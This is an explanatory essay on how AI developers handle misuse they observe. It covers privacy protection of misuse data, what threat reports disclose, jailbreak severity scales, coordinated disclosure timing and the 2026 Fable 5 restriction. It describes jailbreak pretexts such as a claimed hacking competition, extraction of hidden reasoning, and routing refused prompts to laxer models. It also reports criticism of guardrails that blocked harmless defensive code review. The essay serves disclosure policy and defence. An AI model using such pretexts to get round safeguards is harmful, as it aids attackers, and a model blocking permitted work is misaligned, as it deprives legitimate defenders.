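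Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result can become because one person's data is included. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and it can be zero. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more random noise.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the pharmacist's conversation is in the dataset. With δ = 0, seeing the result can multiply the odds by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. That could raise their estimate to about 1.1% at ε = 0.1, 2.7% at ε = 1, and more than 99% at ε = 10. A developer that advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore told its users very little about how well they are protected.

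Before publishing how many accounts used a certain trick, a developer can add random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1 the typical error is about 1.4 accounts, which barely changes a count of 400 but makes a count of one hard to tell from zero.

Differential privacy is unsuitable for turning one observed attack into one test, because a faithful test depends heavily on a single user's conversation, which the definition rules out. It suits counts and trends, such as those used to decide which kinds of fraud need more tests.

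Developers also have to choose whether the privacy guarantee covers each message or each account. If it covers each message at ε = 0.1, a user who sent 100 messages may have a guarantee of only ε = 10. Misuse investigations often involve heavy users, so a guarantee for each account is more meaningful.

### When a model memorises user text

Training can also leak private text, because language models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them later. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one document in the training data.

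Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a model generates a passage seen ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as a passage seen once. If a detail from the user's conversation survives in all 1,000 variants of an attack, the developer has repeated it 1,000 times. The developer therefore has to remove identifiers before proliferation starts.

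The danger also depends on what the developer trains. A chatbot that learns from the variants could repeat the detail to a stranger. A classifier that returns only a score can't write it out, though someone with repeated access might be able to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. This is a good reason to train a classifier on sensitive cases before training the chatbot on them.

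A developer can check for memorisation by adding invented secrets to the training data, such as random account numbers, and then testing whether the model completes them. It can also train with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise at every step. This reduces memorisation but usually makes the model less accurate, especially on rare attacks, because it limits what the model can learn from a few examples. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that companies can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if they show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it.

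### Child sexual abuse material

A company may keep evidence of most kinds of misuse if it protects that evidence properly. But possessing images of child sexual abuse is generally a crime, so a developer can't build a test set from the ones users upload. Removing names doesn't help, since the image itself is illegal and records the abuse of a child.

OpenAI notes that US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to law enforcement. Since 2024, federal law has required providers to preserve the reported material for a year, but this doesn't give them permission to reuse it in tests. As of 2025, federal law also had no general exemption for developers who generate such images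 to test whether a model can be made to produce them.

In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to "make" an indecent image of a child, which includes generating a realistic one with a computer. A tester who got past an image model's safeguards could therefore commit a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under set conditions. The scheme gives researchers without this authorisation no right to make or keep the images.

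Text is less restricted, because both countries' possession laws mainly concern images. A developer can usually store a rewritten request and test whether a model refuses it. But Britain also bans possessing written advice on how to sexually abuse children, which a model that fails the test might produce. For images, a developer can test whether the safeguard blocks the request before the model generates an image. It can also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which child-protection organisations supply so that companies don't need the images themselves. These fingerprints don't match newly generated images, so an authorised organisation has to test for those.

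## What do public reports of misuse give away?

Removing users' details makes a case safer to keep, but a developer must still decide how much of the attack it can describe in public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports describing misuse they have found and stopped. Defenders use these reports to recognise similar activity, but attackers can read them too.

### What developers disclose

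Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of the dating-app case, is most detailed on cyber operations. Anthropic gives each group a code name and describes its targets, the stages of its attacks and what Claude did at each stage. It sometimes adds the group's likely nationality and its members' online aliases. It also lists indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses and domain names that other organisations can look for in their own records. For the dating apps, these include web domains, two app identifiers and ten brand names. Anthropic told only Apple and Google which publisher accounts the apps used and exactly how they evaded store review.

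On biology, Anthropic says it withheld the institutions, the countries and the "specific biological agents or research techniques involved". But it names the virus or group of viruses in three of its five cases, so the omitted information is finer detail, such as which mutations the researchers planned to study. It withheld identities partly out of fairness to the people involved, who were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm.

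Guru and colleagues published totals rather than individual case descriptions for the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions into 482 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking methods. Two thirds of the actors used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. These figures wouldn't help anyone repeat an attack, but they would help a team decide which tests to write. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the actions, so a test set with the same proportions would include very few tests of the technique most closely linked to high-risk actors.

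OpenAI's recent reports cover fewer cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks of accounts, probably run from China. One posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, while the other attacked US tariffs. OpenAI paraphrases what the operators asked ChatGPT to do and reproduces some of the resulting posts. It also describes what the model refused, including personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

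Google publishes more of what attackers typed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) quotes a prompt in which an attacker gave the model the role of a security expert, and shows another that criminals built into Android malware. It also lists the software that attackers use to open and share AI accounts in bulk. But it doesn't name the product in which criminals, probably with a model's help, found a previously unknown way to bypass two-factor login. Google worked with the product's maker to disclose the flaw and disrupt the planned attack.

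Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) illustrates an attack without printing it. An extortionist gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security work. Anthropic published a "simulated" version of the file, with short bracketed descriptions in place of the commands. Readers can see what the file was for and how its author organised it, but they can't run the published version.

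| Report | Disclosed | Withheld or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber cases | Groups, targets, stages of attack, indicators | Most prompts, many victims' names |
| Anthropic, biology cases | Type of research, how users got access, what the classifiers blocked | Institutions, countries, finer scientific detail |
| Guru and colleagues | Totals for each technique, risk scores | Individual accounts, apart from one known group |
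| OpenAI | Likely operators, aims, sample posts, reach | Exact prompts |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Groups, malware, tools, two prompts | The product with the unknown flaw |

### How developers choose the cases

None of these reports can show how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, and Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. These choices affect trends as well as totals. In the study of banned accounts, the share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

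That effect could be large. Suppose investigators document 100 low-risk actors and 50 riskier ones in the first half of the year, so 33% are riskier. In the second half, a new detector helps them document 127 riskier actors and another 100 low-risk ones. The riskier share rises to 56% even if the number of riskier actors using the model hasn't changed. Guru and colleagues also found more actors asking for help inside networks those actors had already entered. This suggests a real change in behaviour, but the same detectors found those requests, so the increase may also reflect better detection.

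Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the September cases, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was generally available for little more than two of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. The report therefore doesn't show that attackers can't misuse these models.

### What an attacker can use

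An attacker gains most from a working exploit, because it needs no further research. Once the developer blocks it, it no longer works on the original model, but it may still work on others. Publishing a dangerous payload can do more lasting damage. If a report printed a model's instructions for making a weapon, later changes to the model would not make them less useful. Details of a software flaw would also remain useful until the software's maker fixed it and users installed the update.

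Reports more often give hints. Google described an attacker who asked Gemini for help with a compromised system and was refused. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful answers, and kept using that pretext for several weeks. Google used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model. By describing the pretext, Google also revealed that this kind of excuse had worked, although many attackers would have thought of this one anyway.

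Anthropic took a greater risk in its section on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It outlined how two Chinese companies had recovered reasoning that Claude normally hides, and said it was still introducing new defences. Another company could try the same approach before those defences are ready.

How much a hint is worth depends on how cheaply an attacker can search without it. One of the companies trying to extract Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then based a larger campaign on the ones that worked. If *k* of *N* techniques work, someone who tries them in random order will need an average of

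(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1)

attempts to find the first. Suppose 12 of 12,000 techniques work. The average is then about 920 attempts. If a report reveals that one class of 100 techniques contains 6 of the 12, the average falls to about 14.

Hints help small and inexperienced attackers most. Saving hundreds of attempts hardly matters to a large operation. The biggest distillation campaign that Anthropic measured, which it attributes to Alibaba, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But someone typing by hand might give up long before the 900th attempt. Failed attempts also give the developer chances to notice the attacker. If each one had a 0.5% chance of leading to a ban, 900 failures would lead to a ban about 99% of the time, and 14 failures only about 7%.

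Attackers also benefit from knowing what a developer detects. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published long lists of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should block. They should always block work such as writing malware, and should block break-in techniques that professional testers use at least until Anthropic can check who is asking. Ordinary debugging and defence should get through. Security engineers can use the lists to understand why the model refused a request, but attackers can also use them to learn what kind of work to imitate. Still, the lists describe only what Anthropic intends the classifiers to do, and a list of their actual mistakes would be much more useful to an attacker.

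Some attackers collect this information for themselves. One group in Anthropic's September report, probably Russian spies, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rewrite the malware until the products no longer did. The developer of a service that gave biologists covert access to Claude wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. Keeping detection methods secret slows such people less than it slows beginners.

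### Why an attack may work on other models

A pretext that exploits the tension between helping with ordinary requests and refusing harmful ones may work on several models, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach both behaviors. Many pretexts also depend on something that no model can verify from the conversation, such as whether the user has permission to test a system. Distillation may add to the problem because, Anthropic warns, a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

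Experiments by Brown and colleagues partly support this. Known jailbreak methods worked better than asking directly on all seven models they attacked, which came from three developers. The best method could differ between models, so the result shows that familiar methods remain useful across developers, not that one exact prompt works everywhere. An exploit aimed at a flaw in one company's classifier may be useless against another's.

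Attackers have good reason to try. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups that used several models for different parts of their work, including a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video generators. The dating-app studio used Claude to write conversations and other companies' models to suggest replies to its human workers and edit photos. When one developer blocks a group like this, the group may already know how to use a competitor's model.

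0DIN, which evaluates jailbreaks that researchers submit, includes this kind of spread in its severity score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25*BV* + 0.15*BM* + 0.3*RT* + 0.3*FD*).

Here *BV* is the share of tested developers that the jailbreak affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models. *RT* measures how well it works across subjects, and *FD* measures how dangerous the results are. A jailbreak with 0.5 for both *RT* and *FD* scores 3.8 if it affects one of five developers and two of ten models, and 7.0 if it affects all of them. In the second case, a report that describes the jailbreak after only one developer has fixed it exposes the other four.

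### Scoring how severe a jailbreak is

0DIN's formula doesn't consider whether attackers can already find the technique. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale does. Anthropic published it with the Fable 5 classifier lists and is developing it with other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

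- **Capability gain (*C*)** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other available models.
- **Breadth (*B*)** is how many different targets or hacking tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation (*W*)** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability (*D*)** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

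Assessors start with capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise they add the four scores,

*S* = *C* + *B* + *W* + *D*,

and convert the total into a provisional level. That level is a floor. Assessors can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. The rule makes it harder for a developer to play down a weakness in its own model, although a developer that assigns the four scores itself could still begin with low ones.

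Publication directly affects a technique's discoverability score. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores zero, while a public one gets the full score. Publishing a technique therefore raises its total by the difference between the full score and its previous discoverability score. This may move it into a higher level, depending on how close it was to the boundary. A trick so obvious that anyone might try it already has the full score, so publishing it adds nothing. By this measure, Google did little harm when it printed the prompt that gave a model an expert's role, because attackers have long used that method.

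Anthropic's example for capability gain is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

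Once a software flaw is public, the software's maker can fix it and scanners can find it, so a model that reveals the flaw gives attackers less and less additional help. Publishing a jailbreak, by contrast, immediately makes the technique easier to obtain. If the technique also helps find new software flaws, fixing one of those flaws doesn't remove the danger.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies relied on CVSS for years to decide what to fix first, although its basic score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an affected system controls. The draft scale has similar gaps. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems, but the same technique would get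 the same score on both. Resilient Cyber also argues that an independent body should own the scale, because the companies drafting it make the models it would be used to assess.

Threat reports could fill one of these gaps by showing which techniques real attackers use. But the scale covers only cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes fraud from its cyber classifiers, so the company would need a different measure for the disguise the dating-app studio used.

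### How much detail does each reader need?

The main argument for publishing more is that other people can act on what a developer finds. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert service for biologists in May 2026, but its operator regained access within days. A ban by one company may also move the misuse to another. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, adds that attackers' growing use of autonomous agents leaves defenders less time to respond. Developers can also act on what outsiders find. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had studied the radio station involved.

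Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. This matters most when the developer has an interest in the story, as OpenAI did when it reported one foreign campaign against data centres and another that seemed linked to false claims about OpenAI itself. OpenAI showed some of the posts, so other researchers can look for the accounts and check its finding that there was almost no engagement. But researchers can't check what the operators asked ChatGPT to do. News coverage doesn't let them check such claims either. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats Anthropic's figures with clear attribution, but only Anthropic has the conversations behind them. Companies with their own evidence provide better support. For example, Microsoft described in July 2026 the same method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi guests that Anthropic reported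 in September.

The argument for publishing less is that reports can teach imitators and warn the people under investigation. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work. By September 2026 it had found similar methods in every class of cyber attacker it investigated. The earlier report may have given some of them the idea, but free software that automates the same steps is a more likely cause, because it supplies working tools instead of a description. Published indicators also lose value quickly, since an attacker can replace a listed domain in minutes, and the Russian group's agents were already rebuilding any malware that security products caught.

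These arguments mostly concern different details. A company protecting its network needs addresses, domains and malware names soon after an attack, and it can use them without seeing the attacker's prompts. Anyone judging how serious AI misuse has become needs to know how the developer chose its cases, how many it left out and how often its safeguards failed. Anthropic gave a rare example of such context, with figures that help attackers very little. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

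Test writers need some detail about the misuse, but seldom the exact prompts. Anthropic's public account of a studio's dating apps summarises the studio's instructions without printing them. A test writer can use that summary to test whether a model will pretend to be human to a paying customer, but not to learn whether the studio's actual instructions would work on another company's model.

Another developer needs the exact exploit to answer that question, or to train a classifier on variants of it, as Peng and colleagues did from a single example. But the developer can receive it privately, under an embargo if necessary, whereas a public report would give it to everyone. Publishing the wording could also put it into later models' training data and make it less useful as a test. The case for publishing more is therefore strongest for indicators, selection rules and failure rates, and weakest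 for working prompts and dangerous answers.

Hints are harder to judge because the same sentence can help both developers and attackers. When Google described the hacking-competition pretext, other developers could test their models against it, and inexperienced attackers could try it. Google had a good case for publishing because it had already strengthened its safeguards and the pretext was easy to guess. Anthropic's outline of how to recover Claude's hidden reasoning was harder to justify because the method was less obvious and the company was still working on its defences.

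## When should an attack be disclosed, and to whom?

When a developer privately sends another company a working exploit, the two must agree on how long to keep it secret. Software companies have handled this for decades through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after an agreed delay, called an embargo.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such reports since 1988. It passes each report to the affected companies, negotiates the timing with them and publishes a notice. It helps most when a flaw affects many companies, because one researcher may not know who they all are.

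### Deadlines for software flaws

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It thinks this deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects waiting for as long as a fix takes because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible way to publish often publish on their own to force the company to act. CERT/CC allows more time when a fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and less when attackers are already using the flaw. Before publication, it may tell anyone it trusts who can help, including companies whose products are unaffected.

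Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team gives users 30 days to install it before publishing. Since July 2025, the team has also announced the company, the product and the deadline within a week of each report. This early notice contains no technical details (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). The 90-day deadline is still in use. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

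Anthropic sets shorter deadlines when its own models find flaws in other people's software. It aims to share details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. By 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects but knew of fixes for only 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were probably recent, but at that rate many deadlines will pass while users are still exposed.

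### When attackers already have the method

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens its 90-day disclosure deadline to seven days if the team finds that attackers are using a flaw against real users. Google accepts that a week may be too short to produce an update, but argues that it is long enough to publish advice, such as temporarily turning off a service, and that attackers compromise more devices each day the flaw goes undisclosed. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* goes further. It treats an embargo as pointless once there is evidence of attacks, and tells everyone involved to end it immediately and publish whatever advice they have.

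AI has made secrecy harder to defend even without such evidence. In April 2026 Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied to two contributors to a security mailing list about embargoes on flaws found with a language model. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to stop keeping them. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed that such flaws "should be considered already publicly known", because another person who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. A later contributor to the discussion added that keeping an embargo takes work, which is wasted if a criminal runs the same tool in the meantime.

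Deployment misuse resembles a flaw under attack, because the developer learned of the method from someone who was using it. An embargo can slow the method's spread, but that person already has it. That doesn't mean the developer should publish it within a week. Google's short deadline exists so that people can protect themselves, and the victims of AI misuse are often not users of the model. The dating apps' customers had no control over how the studio used Claude. A warning about the apps would have helped them, but the text of the studio's instructions would not. Evidence of real use is therefore a good reason to warn the targets and tell other developers at once, but not to publish the exploit.

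Observed misuse also differs from software flaws because there is usually no outsider to press for disclosure. Software disclosure depends on researchers who find flaws in other people's products and can set a deadline and threaten to publish. When a developer finds misuse in its own traffic, usually nobody else knows except the attacker, so the developer alone decides whether to tell anyone.

### Publishing early or late

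A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose one criminal group has a jailbreak, other groups discover it independently at a rate of λ per day, and the developer blocks it on day *R*. Harm is measured in attacker-days, where one attacker-day means that one group can use the method for one day. If nobody publishes before the repair, the total is

*H* = *R* + λ*R*²/2.

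The first term covers the original group. The second covers the λ*R* groups that discover the jailbreak before day *R*, who have it for an average of *R*/2 days each. If someone publishes the method on an earlier day *P*, another *A* groups start using it, which adds *A*(*R* − *P*).

Suppose λ is 0.1, so a new group finds the jailbreak every ten days, and publishing it on day 7 brings in 20 more groups. A repair takes ten days of work. A developer who responds promptly starts on day 0. A slow developer finishes on day 90 if no one publishes the jailbreak, but starts immediately if someone does.

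| Developer | Publication | Repair | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | After the repair | Day 10 | 15 |
| Prompt | Day 7 | Day 10 | 75 |
| Slow | After the repair | Day 90 | 495 |
| Slow | Day 7 | Day 17 | 231 |

Early publication multiplies the harm by five if the developer is fast and cuts it by more than half if the developer is slow. The two policies cause equal harm if the developer would otherwise take about 59 days. But a private report with a firm deadline can cause less harm than either. If the prospect of publication on day 45 persuades the slow developer to start work immediately, it finishes on day 10 and the total harm is 15.

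Publication can also help potential victims take precautions. In the prompt developer's case, publishing on day 7 would be justified only if those precautions prevented more than 90% of the harm after that day. Turning off a vulnerable service might prevent that much, but people targeted through a jailbroken chatbot rarely have a similar option. The calculation also assumes every group does equal harm, although one competent group could do more damage than twenty beginners.

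### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

The calculation assumes that the danger ends when the flaw is fixed, which is seldom true of a jailbreak. The same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a fix usually lowers the success rate without bringing it to zero. If 1% of attempts still succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An embargo that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" therefore needs a definition of "fixed", such as a maximum success rate on a set of variants of the attack.

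A repair may also cover only part of the problem. The classifiers that Peng and colleagues trained were much better at stopping the original attacks than altered versions of them, so publishing a jailbreak after the repair can still help someone find another. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Some repairs also cause more harmless requests to be blocked, a side effect that software patches seldom have.

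Customers can't patch a hosted model, so they have few ways to protect themselves while they wait for the developer to fix it. But the developer can update the model for everyone at once, and nobody needs 30 days to install anything. With downloadable models, however, no update reaches the copies people already have.

The same method may also work on models from several developers, who won't all finish their repairs on the same day. CERT/CC suggests shorter embargoes when many companies are involved, because the chance of a leak grows quickly. If each of five companies has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 23%. With twenty companies it is 64%. Disclosure may therefore have to come before the slowest developer has finished.

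### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model within about a day of hearing about it. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards that week and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models.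 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

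Anthropic said that night that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's later tests supported this account. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this one, new releases would stop across the industry.

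David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the order had not gone through a review by other departments and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic,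 CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's main concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. By then, Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

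Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave three Claude models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, "not a guardrail bypass", and thinks no company could block it without making its model worse at defence.

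Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had chosen her. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), but by her account her colleagues hadn't seen the paper, so the letter isn't an independent check of her reading. Her description also supports the other side on one point, because a model that refuses a request and then does much the same work when someone rephrases it has a safeguard that failed. But Anthropic had deliberately set that safeguard to block some harmless work, so it could fail without giving an attacker anything new.

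Talks in Washington were deadlocked by 16 June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Moussouris still objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

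Much of the dispute was about severity. Officials judged the jailbreak by the abilities they believed the safeguards were holding back, while Anthropic judged it by what the output added to tools already available to anyone. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published only after the controls ended, uses Anthropic's standard. Amazon's technique would probably get the lowest rating on that scale, based on Anthropic's test results, but a government that distrusted Anthropic would have little reason to accept a score based on the company's own tests. An agreed scale would have helped only if someone both sides trusted had run the tests.

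The parties also had not agreed on a timetable. Even Google's seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting would have given Anthropic until at least 16 June, and neither side said attackers were using Amazon's technique.

### Terms for outside researchers

After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may publish their findings once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers. The channel pays researchers nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcome it in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* and complain that it is an exception.

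For jailbreaks that concern biological, chemical and similar weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI pay researchers through bounty programmes that require an NDA. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal even fixed jailbreaks without its consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, replies and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed one of these agreements may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's rules are much looser for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customer accounts. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish these flaws, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

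Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to give a successful attack a low grade. Some companies may not grade reports at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may not respond because they fear creating a record that someone could later use to prove negligence in court, but they have no direct evidence of this.

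Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has offered researchers outside the bounty programmes a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. The claim that these researchers have nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to a developer therefore goes too far. But the form covers a narrow class of attacks at one company, so it answers only a small part of the complaint.

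Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* says only that the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality. A stronger reason for developers to keep attacks confidential is that a leaked exploit or set of weapon instructions could do harm even after the developer fixes the flaw.

That danger justifies keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs require this. Under their proposal, researchers could still describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They could also notify governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their grading criteria, and researchers could ideally appeal to an independent expert. An indefinite ban on mentioning repaired jailbreaks mainly protects the developer's reputation. The proposal would instead keep nearly everything an attacker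 could use secret while letting people know that a serious jailbreak had existed and how long the repair took.

Google doesn't believe that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to follow up. They also dispute that fixes take so long, since developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

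Anthropic's estimates of repair times suggest that Google is right about some weaknesses. But slow repairs are a reason to agree on a longer embargo, and researchers still need someone to report weaknesses to. Google's response to the hacking-competition pretext shows that a single case can be useful.

### Telling other developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and defences. This may be the most important channel for attacks found in user traffic, because no outside researcher is involved who could warn other companies. A developer could share the exploit and its test variants without sharing the user's conversation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. If members published each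 year how many jailbreaks they shared and how long repairs typically took, outsiders could judge whether the agreement works, and attackers would learn very little.

Outside researchers have to find the right recipients themselves. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which could be a crime to attach. The comparison covers what each system offers, not how quickly anyone acts on a report.

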